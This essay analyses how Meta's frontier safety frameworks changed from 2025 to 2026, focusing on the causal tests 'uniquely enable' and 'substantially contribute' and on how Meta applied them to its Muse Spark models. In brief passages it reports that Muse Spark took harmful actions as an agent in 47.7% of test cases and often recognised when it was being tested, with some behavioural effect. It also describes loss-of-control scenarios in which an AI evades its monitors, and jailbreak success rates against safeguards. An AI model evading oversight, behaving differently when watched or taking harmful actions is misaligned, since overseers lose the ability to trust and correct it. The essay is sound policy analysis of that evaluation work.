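# "Substantially contribute": how Meta decides whether an AI model counts as a cause of catastrophic risk

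## What Meta changed between 2025 and 2026

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for the worst harms its most advanced AI models might make possible. In it, the company names those harms, sets the point at which a model becomes too risky to handle in the ordinary way, and commits to certain steps once a model reaches that point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

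On 3 February 2025 Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 ("the 2025 framework"). The opening section ties it to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Meta signed in May 2024. AI companies made these voluntary promises around the Seoul AI summit, and one of them was to publish a framework of this kind. Meta renamed the second version, dated 7 April 2026, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ("the 2026 framework").

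Both versions need a test for when a model counts as a cause of a catastrophe that has many other causes. In 2025 Meta reserved its most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. In 2026 it made "substantially contribute" the main test and kept "uniquely enable" for one part of the most serious rating.

### From catastrophic outcome to risk rating

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms that could plausibly follow directly from access to frontier AI. One is the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Many other companies instead start with a capability, such as skill at designing pathogens, and ask whether a model has it.

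For each outcome, Meta then writes one or more threat scenarios, which are courses of events that may be sufficient to produce the outcome. In one scenario under the weapons outcome, small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors acquire enough scientific capability to succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows. Meta next identifies the abilities a model would need for the scenario to work and tests for them. In this example, those abilities include supplying graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and explaining it to non-experts. Meta uses the test results in choosing one of three ratings, which it calls risk thresholds: critical, high, and moderate or lower.

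*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the general method. Developers test how much a model would help a malicious actor complete a predefined scenario, and they set levels in proportion to that help. Uplift is the usual term for the improvement in a person's or group's ability to complete a task when they have access to a model. Both of Meta's glossaries describe measuring uplift with the same kind of experiment, in which one group gets the model and a control group gets only existing resources such as textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

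Meta gave two reasons for this approach in 2025. First, the outcomes it wants to prevent change more slowly than AI capabilities, so thresholds based on outcomes should last longer. Second, a capability may do no harm by itself, so a company that judges risk by capabilities may overstate it. The second argument depends on how well the scenarios reflect the ways harm could actually occur, and Meta acknowledges in both versions that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop.

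An outcome must also pass four tests before Meta includes it. It must have an identifiable causal path, and the harm must be catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate in its effects or beyond feasible remedy. Meta changed the third test in 2026. Under the 2025 wording, a harm was "net new" if nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and resources. The 2026 wording excludes general-purpose AI from those tools and resources. A harm that another company's model already makes possible could have fallen out of scope under the old wording, but stays in scope under the new one. But the control group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models. Meta therefore uses one baseline (the situation without the model, against which its effect is measured) to choose outcomes and another to measure uplift.

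Meta also changed some scenarios. In 2025, the first cyberattack scenario required an AI system to compromise a fully patched environment with state-of-the-art protection, end to end and without human help. In the 2026 scenario, the environment needs only security typical of its class, and the AI system need only "substantially contribute" to the compromise. Meta also added loss of control as a risk domain, with scenarios in which an AI system disables or evades its monitors and no human attacker is required. "High" therefore has a somewhat different meaning in 2026 than in 2025, even apart from the change in causal wording.

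### The two texts side by side

The 2025 wording below follows the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. AGORA labels its copy unofficial and omits most footnotes. Press quotations from the time match the copy where they overlap, but they don't cover the glossary. For example, Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* quoted the same phrases on reducing risk "to moderate levels" and on restricting access to "a small number of experts".

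| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniquely enable" | The model is "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. Critical applies if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | The model is "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. The second sentence is gone |
| "Substantially contribute" | No definition | The model is "a material factor in a given outcome" |
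| Critical: test | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Continued development could substantially contribute to any threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context |
| Critical: action | "Stop development". Only a small number of experts keep access. Work resumes once Meta has identified adequate mitigations | "Develop with Mitigations". Meta tightens access to the model's weights. Development goes on only with catastrophic risks at acceptable levels, deployment only after mitigations bring risk down to moderate or lower |
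| High: test | The model provides "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario but does not enable any | Deployment could substantially contribute to any threat scenario |
| High: action | "Do not release". Only a core research team has access. Meta mitigates the risk to moderate levels | "Deploy with mitigations". Deployment goes ahead only after validated mitigations bring risk down to moderate or lower |
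| Moderate: test | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Relevant capabilities, but no substantial contribution in any plausible development or deployment setting |
| Moderate: action | "Release" | "Deploy" |

The sentence that Meta dropped from the glossary was the clearest statement of causation in either document. It amounted to what lawyers call a but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. In 2026 Meta defines "uniquely enable" only with the words "essential controlling factor". "Essential" still suggests a but-for test, but Meta no longer states one. The new definition, "a material factor", has no number, worked example or comparison to show how large a factor must be.

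### Which phrase replaced which

In the change log at the end of the 2026 framework, Meta writes that it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as "the primary standard" for both the high and the critical ratings. The changes to the thresholds are more complicated than a swap of one phrase for the other.

Meta still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", but a model can now reach the critical level in either of two ways. The first is that its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta's examples of development are training the model and building scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). For chemical and biological risks, Meta also mentions stolen weights, internal use and the model acting autonomously, all of which can do harm before any full release. The second is that deployment could uniquely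 enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it has proposed. The only test for the high level is whether deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

This changed what separates a high rating from a critical one. In 2025 the rating depended on how much the model helped, with significant help rated high and indispensable help rated critical. Now it depends largely on when the danger arises. A model is rated high if it becomes a material factor only once people outside Meta can use it, and critical if it is already a material factor during development. The degree of causation separates the two ratings only where the older phrase still applies.

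The change log is also a poor guide to what the high rating used to require. In 2025, Meta introduced its thresholds by saying they were based on how far a model would uniquely enable a scenario, but the same section and the table defined high and moderate by uplift. A high rating required "significant uplift", which Meta explained as significantly better performance on key capabilities or tasks needed for the catastrophic outcome. A model that enabled a scenario fell outside the high category. For the high rating, then, "substantially contribute" replaced "significant uplift", which is much closer in meaning than "uniquely enable", and any claim that the new wording is stricter has to take that into account. Meta did not provide a measurement for either "significant uplift" or "substantially contribute". It said in a 2025 footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive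 metrics for uplift, and it left the final judgement to senior decision-makers.

The new wording fixes one defect. Under the 2025 table, a model that would uniquely enable a scenario, but whose risk Meta could mitigate, was neither critical nor high. Critical required a risk that Meta could not mitigate, and high excluded any model that enabled a scenario. Elsewhere in the 2025 text, Meta assigned every uniquely enabling model to critical, so it is hard to tell what it intended. In 2026, a uniquely enabling model whose risk Meta can mitigate is at least high, since an essential controlling factor is presumably also a material one.

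Meta also uses the new phrase outside the ratings. The phrase helps determine which models the framework covers, because a new model can qualify as frontier AI if it is at least as advanced as one that, without safeguards, could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta uses it again when assessing residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Meta therefore asks about substantial contribution twice, first when it rates the model without safeguards to decide what the model needs, and then to decide whether the safeguards have worked.

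### What a rating now requires

Meta's label for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026, but the rules changed less than the labels suggest. In 2025, Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate levels, and it could release moderate-risk models. Tom's Guide took this to mean no release until mitigations were in place, and TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* described the high rating as a bar on releasing a model "in its current state". However, the 2025 text also states without qualification that Meta would not release a high-risk model externally. The 2026 framework resolves this ambiguity by allowing release once Meta has defined, implemented and validated the mitigations.

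The change at critical goes deeper. In 2025 Meta undertook to pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, and to work through four steps:

1. Reduce the risk to moderate levels as far as possible.
2. Run a threat-modelling exercise to find out whether other barriers still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe.
3. If they did, add new scenarios to the framework to represent those barriers, and rate the model again.
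4. If they did not, keep looking for mitigations and develop the model no further until adequate ones had turned up.

The third step let Meta lower a critical model's rating. The 2025 scenarios each described one essential part of the path to catastrophe, so a model could enable that part without making the catastrophe achievable. For example, a model might make difficult laboratory work feasible for unskilled people who still had no way to obtain a restricted material. Meta could add a scenario about obtaining that material, find that the model did not help with it, and move the model from critical to high in the next version of the framework. There is some logic to this, because the model alone could not produce the catastrophe, but it also meant that Meta could lower a rating by revising its own document, without any change to the model.

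The 2026 table has no such step. Meta now says its scenarios aim to simulate the path from end to end, which leaves less room for a missed barrier. Meta can still add, remove or revise scenarios and re-evaluate models afterwards. This could lower a model's rating from critical, but the framework no longer prescribes this process as a response to a critical finding.

Meta also took the words "stop development" out of its introduction. In 2025, it promised that if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop development and apply the measures in its table. The 2026 introduction refers only to the table, which allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The explanatory text is stricter, allowing Meta to continue only once its risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate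 or lower. If the explanatory text governs, the 2026 rule requires more before work resumes than the 2025 rule, under which Meta only had to identify adequate mitigations. If the table governs, whether development continues depends on what level of risk Meta finds acceptable. Under either reading, Meta has dropped the automatic pause that came first in 2025.

### Reasons and later versions

In the 2026 framework, Meta promises to justify each update in the change log, but it lists the changes there without giving reasons. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement a day later, calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and mentions a wider range of risks, stronger deployment decisions and new reports on individual models. The announcement does not discuss the move from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", or the end of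 the stop rule.

The announcement also introduced Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. In a preparedness report, the company publicly describes a model's risk tests, its safeguards and the decision on whether to release it. Meta had tested Muse Spark, then its newest language model, and found "elevated risks prior to mitigations".

Version 2.0 appears to be current. Meta was still applying the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, and no later version had surfaced by early October. In that report, Meta could not rule out that the model met the high threshold in two domains without safeguards, and it released the model with mitigations.

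## How Meta tests whether a model substantially contributes

Meta has no direct measure of substantial contribution. Under the 2026 framework, it runs tests that stand in for one, and two of its officers decide what the results amount to. Meta sets out the procedure in roughly this order:

1. Choose threat scenarios. Staff consider what the model is likely to be able to do and how Meta plans to release it, and hold workshops with experts to look for scenarios the framework has missed.
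2. Screen the model. Testers run fairly simple tests on a version without safeguards.
3. Test it harder. If the model does well enough on the screening tests, testers move on to more realistic ones. These may include uplift studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of the model.
4. Assign a rating of critical, high, or moderate or lower.
5. Add safeguards, and attack them to see whether they hold.
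6. Judge the residual risk and decide on release.

Meta clears models that score low on the screening tests and does more testing on those that score high. A test that understates a model's abilities could therefore clear a dangerous model, so Meta tries to make the model perform as well as it can. Testers may train the model to stop refusing requests, give it tools and let it work for a long time. If Meta is considering an open-weight release, in which anyone can download and alter the model, testers also train it further in the dangerous subject, as an attacker might.

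Meta considers the release plan again when it judges residual risk, usually through another threat-modelling exercise. For a model available only through Meta's services, it assumes a skilled attacker who uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. For an open-weight model, it also assumes an attacker who can retrain the model. The same model can therefore receive different ratings under different release plans.

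### Who assigns the rating

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the pre-safeguard rating. The framework is less clear about who approves a release. One passage allows either officer to approve it, while another requires approval from the Chief AI Officer, who also supervises the Director. Outside experts may help with scenarios and tests, but the framework gives nobody outside the company a say in the rating.

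The officers have much less guidance for separating high from critical than for separating moderate from high. For loss of control, Meta plans to decide between high and critical through further threat modelling and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its cybersecurity thresholds stop at high. No particular score makes a model critical in any of the three domains.

Theft of the model's weights, one of the dangers that can make a model critical before release, is the hardest case to judge. A thief would have the model without most of Meta's safeguards, much like the version Meta tests before it assigns a rating. If that version could help an attacker after an unprotected public release, it could presumably help a thief too. To rate such a model high rather than critical, the officers must judge that theft is unlikely enough, or that a thief could do less with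 the model than the public could. Meta gives no figure for either judgment.

### The published numbers

Meta's most detailed rule covers two of its three cybersecurity outcomes, network break-ins and the exploitation of unknown software flaws. The screening tests include capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles where the player exploits a weakness to find a hidden string of text. The score is the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If a model working without hints scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta rates it provisionally high and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until harder tests are finished.

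The framework's sentence on this escalation is garbled. It sends a model on to harder tests if the model "achieves below established thresholds pass@10 ≥ 75%" in any category, which could mean either meeting the threshold or falling below it. The next two sentences show that it means meeting the threshold, because they apply the provisional high rating to models that do and exempt the rest from further testing.

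For the harder tests, Meta says it looks for "reliable and consistent success", but in its example for network break-ins, the model needs to complete only one challenge on a realistic, company-sized network from start to finish, within ten attempts and without setting off standard alarms. For software flaws, the example is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta has not set thresholds for the third outcome, large-scale fraud. It plans to do so after working out what currently limits scammers.

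In biology, the published numbers measure safeguards. Meta uses BioTIER, a set of prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that a safe system should mostly refuse. Its example criteria are that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the prompts, and at least 40% when testers apply a typical set of jailbreaks. No capability score puts a model in the high risk category. Where possible, Meta compares capability results with a level, such as expert performance, that it believes would remove an obstacle for an attacker.

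For loss of control, one screening checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete, on its own, software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. A model that reaches this checkpoint faces harder tests, including research tasks typical of a senior engineer at Meta. It should also score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of how often it takes harmful actions as an agent. Meta presents the biology and loss-of-control figures as examples and may revise them.

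### Muse Spark and the rating for chemical and biological risk

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes how Meta tested the model's scientific knowledge, its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work and its use of biological software. Meta also tested the model on "bottlenecks", the practical obstacles that would otherwise stop or deter an attacker. Experts designed the tasks and the scoring schemes. Meta counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least 50% of the available points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. Muse Spark reached the 50% mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on the operational side of an attack.

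These cut-offs are uncertain. Meta reports that experts can disagree about how to design such tasks and what score would matter in the real world. They disagreed so much about which mistakes should count as critical failures that Meta left critical failures out of the published scores. A second group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers, and their feedback supported the view that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta's list of chemical and biological capability tests includes no uplift study, so the results measure how well the model answered rather than how much better people did with its help. Meta rated Muse Spark high even though an unnamed open-weight model did about as well on the bottleneck tasks.

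Meta gave the rating because it was "unable to rule out" that public deployment without safeguards "could materially contribute" to its threat scenarios. This is a weaker finding than the rating might suggest, because Meta did not establish that Muse Spark was a material factor in any scenario. Elsewhere in the report, Meta uses firmer wording for the same evidence. In the abstract, it says the model was "likely" to reach the high category, and in the governance section it refers to "capabilities to substantially contribute".

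There is a good case for letting doubt count towards a high rating, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model would help cause one. A mistaken high rating means some extra safeguards for Meta and perhaps a delay. But the rating then depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A company with vague tests may be unable to rule out risks in a model that better tests might clear, so two models with a high rating may not be equally dangerous.

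Meta also has to resolve the doubt before release. A moderate rating requires that the model could not substantially contribute, so the safeguards have to be strong enough for Meta to rule out that possibility.

### The evidence for the safeguards

Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the 501 BioTIER prompts. When Meta applied five fixed jailbreaks, the refusal rate stayed between 92.6% and 99.2%. Both results are far above the example criteria of 80% and 40%.

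Some models fail the 80% criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 met it with 95.4%, but GPT-5.4 scored 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.5%. The 40% criterion is much easier, and all three models met it under all five jailbreaks. Meta tested these models without the extra protections of their consumer apps, so the comparison favours Meta AI.

Fixed jailbreaks are also easier to resist than adaptive attacks. In a separate test of requests that break Meta's general content rules, an attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. That test was not specific to weapons, and it used the model without the extra protections in Meta AI, so it doesn't show that the biological safeguards would fail as often. Meta plans to add adaptive attacks to its chemical and biological tests. It also monitors users for persistent misuse, but keeps the details private to avoid weakening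 the system.

With these safeguards, Meta rated the residual risk moderate or lower. The refusal rates are good evidence that Meta AI withholds dangerous answers when people ask directly or use familiar jailbreaks, but no score rules out the assistant being a material factor in an attack. Meta's own officers made the final judgement after consulting the company's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

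### Muse Spark and the rating for cybersecurity

The cybersecurity rule depends on ten-attempt scores for each category of challenge, but Meta published only one-attempt scores for the categories. It published ten-attempt scores for two whole sets of challenges. One was CyBench, a public collection of 40 professional-level challenges, and the other was a set of 198 that Meta assembled from past competitions and its own work.

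| Category | CyBench | Meta's set |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, one attempt | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| Forensics, one attempt | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| Exploitation, one attempt | 73.8% | 54.5% |
| Reverse engineering, one attempt | 67.1% | 78.2% |
| Web security, one attempt | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Miscellaneous, one attempt | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| All categories, one attempt | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| All categories, ten attempts | 79.0% | 86.4% |

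These figures are enough to show that Muse Spark crossed the 75% line. With one attempt per challenge, it scored above 75% in CyBench forensics and in three categories of Meta's own set, and more attempts cannot lower the chance of solving one. Under the framework's rule, it was provisionally high until Meta had finished the harder tests.

After those tests, Meta brought its cybersecurity risk rating back down to moderate or lower, even without safeguards. The security company Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, ten scenarios in which a model must carry out a chain of attack steps across several machines. Muse Spark made twenty attempts at each scenario and completed none. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was competent at scouting a target and sometimes broke in, but did not consistently combine these steps into a longer operation.

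This fits Meta's example threshold for network break-ins, which only a completed attack would meet. It fits less well with the phrase "substantially contribute", because a model could be a material factor in an attack that a person finishes. Muse Spark solved 19 of Irregular's 27 single-task challenges, and Meta acknowledges that reliable performance on separate stages may meaningfully help attackers who can manage the rest. But Irregular counted a challenge as solved after one success in twenty attempts, so the 19 solved challenges don't establish reliability. Still, Meta gave partial help more weight in chemistry and biology, where good answers on separate obstacles supported a high rating, than in cybersecurity, where it gave more weight to whether the model could carry out the whole attack alone.

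Meta also rated loss of control moderate or lower, though Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on the agent test, close to the example limit of 50%. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, and Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities.

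### Later Muse models

Meta changed only one rating in the two later reports on Muse Spark models, raising the pre-safeguard cybersecurity rating from moderate or lower to high in July. The table gives the pre-safeguard ratings for the Muse Spark models and for Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, report of 28 April 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
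| Muse Spark Contemplating, 3 June 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July 2026 | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower, "inferred" | Moderate or lower, "inferred" |

For each of the three Muse Spark models, Meta judged the residual risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower in every domain.

The June model reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents on one problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the model's BioTIER refusal rate as 95.4%, slightly below Muse Spark's but well above the 80% criterion. Meta did not repeat the cybersecurity tests in which a model uses tools to attack a target. It argued that users could reach the new model only through a chat window without such tools, and that the April tests had already allowed for tools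 without finding high risk. It also argued that, for a given amount of generated text, the new set-up would not meaningfully improve performance on offensive tasks. This last argument rests on an assumption that Meta could have checked by repeating the tests.

For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta reported a one-attempt score of 92.9% on CyBench, up from 65.4%. On CyScenarioBench, the score rose only from 0.0% to 0.5%, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. If the test still used Irregular's April design of ten scenarios with twenty attempts at each, 0.5% would be one success in 200 attempts. Meta still said it could not rule out a high rating, so it now treated doubt as a reason for a high rating in cybersecurity too.

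Meta had also widened access to Muse Spark 1.1 by letting outside developers connect it to their own software and tools, and Meta centred its assessment on that use. The effect of wider access is hard to separate from that of greater capabilities. The framework ties a high rating to deployment, but in the July report Meta described the threshold in terms of the model's capabilities.

Open-weight releases are a harder test of the procedure, because protections on Meta's servers do not apply to a downloaded model. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised then to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, marks two of the three ratings as "inferred", which suggests that Meta derived them from other results instead of running the full tests.

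Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gave its size as 816 billion parameters, compared with Glimmer's 30 billion. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reported that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 and has extra safety training for use outside Meta's controls.

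Under the framework, Meta should update a preparedness report when a model moves from closed to open release, and should test the safeguards against attackers who retrain the model. Meta's April and June assessments left out malicious retraining because users did not have the weights. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high in two domains before safeguards. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable, Meta would have to show that the extra safety training survives attempts to remove it.

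Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). By mid-October, no framework rating had surfaced for Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open. None had surfaced for the closed Muse Spark 1.2, which LLM Reference dates to 5 August, or for Muse Spark 1.3, whose release *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 September.

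## What "a material factor" means and whether it is stricter

To apply the but-for test in its 2025 framework, Meta had to judge whether the threat scenario would still happen without "this particular model".

The test works well when there is a single cause but badly when several causes are interchangeable. Suppose three companies each release a model that can guide an unskilled group through the same laboratory work. If one company withdraws its model, the group can switch to another, so no single model is indispensable, even though the group would fail if all three were withdrawn. Because the test refers to "this particular model", Meta cannot consider the three together. As more companies reach a dangerous level of capability, it becomes less likely that any of their models meets the test.

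Meta wanted a narrow test. It wrote in 2025 that it aimed to manage catastrophic risk without "unduly hindering innovation" in models that pose no such risk. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equivalent one. But the argument depends on equivalent models staying available, and every company can make it by pointing to the others.

### How courts have handled the same problem

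Courts in negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, usually start with the but-for test, but it can fail when harm has more than one cause. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, the jury had to consider whether a fire started by a railway engine had merged with another fire before it burned the claimant's property. If each fire would have done the damage alone, neither passes the but-for test. The court approved an instruction that made the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

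This idea became the "substantial factor" test. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many American courts follow, used the test in its first two summaries of negligence law. It dropped the test from the third in 2010 because it considered the test confusing and thought courts had misused it. Some courts had used "substantial" to accept causes that fail the but-for test, and others to demand more than but-for causation. The Institute went back to the but-for test and added a separate rule for cases like the merging fires, where each cause would have been enough by itself.

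British courts use the phrase "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had developed lung disease from silica dust that came from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable. Lord Reid considered any contribution material if it was too big to dismiss as trivial. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor". In ordinary English, "substantially contribute" suggests a large contribution, but on Lord Reid's reading a material factor could be quite small.

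The US Supreme Court considered how much contribution is enough in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about a dealer whose customer died after taking heroin and other drugs. The government argued that the heroin only had to contribute to the death. Justice Scalia asked whether a drug would count if it made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and answered that nobody knew. The Court required but-for causation instead.

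Meta does not cite negligence law for its definition. Courts judge harm that has already happened, but Meta has to estimate what a model might do, so it cannot avoid Scalia's question about percentages.

### A worked example

Suppose a small group with little training attempts a threat scenario. These figures are invented:

| What the group can use | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2% |
| Any one of three rival models | 20% |
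| The model under test | 21% |

The model under test does not uniquely enable the scenario, because the group could use a rival model and do almost as well. Even if there were no rival models, the group would sometimes succeed without AI, so it would still be false to say the scenario "would not occur" without the model.

Whether the model is a material factor depends on what it is compared with. Over 1,000 attempts, the group would succeed about 210 times with the model, 200 times with a rival model and 20 times with no AI. Removing only this model would therefore prevent about 10 successes, because the group would use a rival instead, while removing all four models would prevent about 190.

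One way to divide the credit between the models is the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing out a joint result. Any of the four models would supply the first 18 points of improvement, so each gets a quarter of that, or 4.5 points. The model under test also gets the extra point that only it provides, for a total of 5.5. Meta does not propose such a rule, but the same model's contribution is now 1, 5.5 or 19 points under three reasonable methods.

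Marginal risk is the difference between what a model makes possible and what existing tools already allow. If Meta used rival models as the baseline, it would be measuring the marginal risk of its own release. The order of release would then matter. The first company to reach 20% adds 18 points to the group's chances, but a second company with an equally capable model adds nothing, so the first might have to restrict its model while the second could release freely.

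Small increases can also add up. If each new model raises the chance of success by 2 points over the best existing one, ten releases raise it from 20% to 40% without any single release looking important. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem. One solution is to compare every model with the tools available in a fixed year, but the Forum warns that this may prove too inflexible as the wider risk changes. It considers the choice of baseline an open question.

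### The baselines in Meta's text

Meta's definition of "substantially contribute" contains no baseline. Other parts of the 2026 framework contain three, which give different answers in the example:

| Part of the framework | Baseline | Points the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Net new" test for choosing outcomes | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | 19 |
| Cybersecurity scenarios | What is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" | 19 or 1 |
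| Uplift studies | Existing resources, including existing AI models | 1 |

The cybersecurity baseline is ambiguous because Meta's glossary defines frontier AI as a model "that we are developing for deployment", which would mean only Meta's own models. On that reading, the baseline still includes rival models, and the model being assessed adds 1 point. Meta more likely meant a world without any company's frontier AI, in which case the model adds 19 points. In 2025, Meta instead compared the cost of an AI-run attack with the price of similar services on the black market.

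The other two passages also do not establish how Meta should rate a model. The "net new" test determines which catastrophes belong in the framework, not how much a model contributes to them. The definition of an uplift study describes one kind of experiment, which Meta may choose not to run. It also does not specify whether the control group's AI models have their safeguards switched on. If rival models refuse dangerous requests and the model under test does not, the study could show a large uplift even when the underlying models are equally capable.

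Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk even though an open-weight model had similar bottleneck results. This suggests that Meta did not subtract the help attackers could already get from other AI. The framework's rule on which models it covers also supports this reading, since a new model can be covered even if it adds nothing to what an older one can do.

This may be a change from 2025, when Meta used comparable models to decide where it needed deeper tests to separate high from moderate risk. In 2026, it still tracks comparable models and publishes their results for "comparative context", and the two officers who assign ratings could still give those results more weight in a future decision. Comparing a model with no AI is useful for measuring how dangerous a capability is, and comparing it with rival models is useful for measuring what difference a release would make,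 but Meta has not committed to using either baseline for its ratings.

### Other wording for the same idea

Meta also describes a model's contribution in several other ways in the 2026 framework:

| Wording | Use |
|---|---|
| "Contribute", with no adverb | A model that performs too poorly to contribute to any scenario is moderate or lower |
| "Meaningfully contribute" | Part of the definition of critical for chemical and biological risk |
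| "Material increase" | The rise in chemical and biological risk that tests should detect |
| "Materially enable" | What a model with safeguards must be unable to do to any catastrophic outcome |
| "Level of uplift" | The basis of the thresholds for "weaponization" |

Most of these are probably loose drafting, but "meaningfully contribute" could affect a rating. In the general table, a model is critical only if its continued development could *substantially* contribute. In the chemical and biological section, the model need only be able to contribute *meaningfully* before full deployment. If "meaningfully" is the lower standard, a model could be critical under the chemical and biological section but not under the general table.

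The phrase "materially enable" could make the test for safeguards less strict. Enabling something usually means making it possible, so a model with safeguards might still help an attacker a good deal without enabling the attack. The moderate rating is stricter because it rules out any substantial contribution.

In one of Meta's cybersecurity scenarios, an AI system substantially contributes to breaking into a computer network. A model is rated high if its deployment could substantially contribute to that scenario, so if you read this literally, the test applies twice. Meta presumably meant to apply it once.

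Meta's definition also refers to a factor in an "outcome", while the thresholds refer to a "threat scenario". A threat scenario can occur without the catastrophe, because it only *may* be sufficient to produce it. For example, a group might succeed at the necessary laboratory work with a model's help but fail to spread the agent. The model would then have been a material factor in the scenario but not in a catastrophic outcome, since none occurred.

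Meta comes closest to a workable meaning of "a material factor" when it writes about bottlenecks. In biology, where possible, it compares test results with the level that would remove an existing bottleneck. In cybersecurity, its harder tests include automating any attack step that is currently a bottleneck. It keeps nuclear risk out of the main framework partly because the bottleneck there is obtaining materials, which expert information does not solve.

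From these passages, one could define a material factor as a model that removes an obstacle that currently stops attackers. This definition would be easier to test than the current one, and it would explain why a model that gives good answers isn't always dangerous. But Meta has not adopted it, and it conflicts with the example threshold for network break-ins, under which a model is rated high only after it completes a whole attack.

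### How the strictness of each rating changed

Meta called the 2026 framework "more rigorous". Whether that is true of the causal test depends on the rating.

The critical rating now covers more models, because a model that could be a material factor during development no longer has to be indispensable to be rated critical. If the scenarios are held constant, nearly every model that was critical before still is. The possible exception is a model that would uniquely enable a scenario but whose risk Meta can mitigate, which may now be rated only high.

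The effect on the high rating is unclear. A model could meet the old standard, "significant uplift", by improving performance on key tasks, but it must now be able to contribute substantially to a whole scenario. Suppose a model raises a group's success at a difficult laboratory task from 30% to 60%, but the group still cannot obtain a restricted ingredient. That improvement might have been enough for a high rating under the 2025 wording, but under the 2026 wording Meta could decide that the model is not a material factor because the group still cannot carry out the scenario.

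The new wording could also cover models that the old wording did not, mainly because Meta replaced "provides" with "could". Meta now rates a model moderate or lower only if the model is *unable* to contribute substantially, while in 2025 it was enough that the model *would not* provide significant uplift. Meta applied the new wording this way when it treated Muse Spark 1.1 as high because it could not rule that rating out. The change of verb may matter more in practice than the change from "significant" to "substantial".

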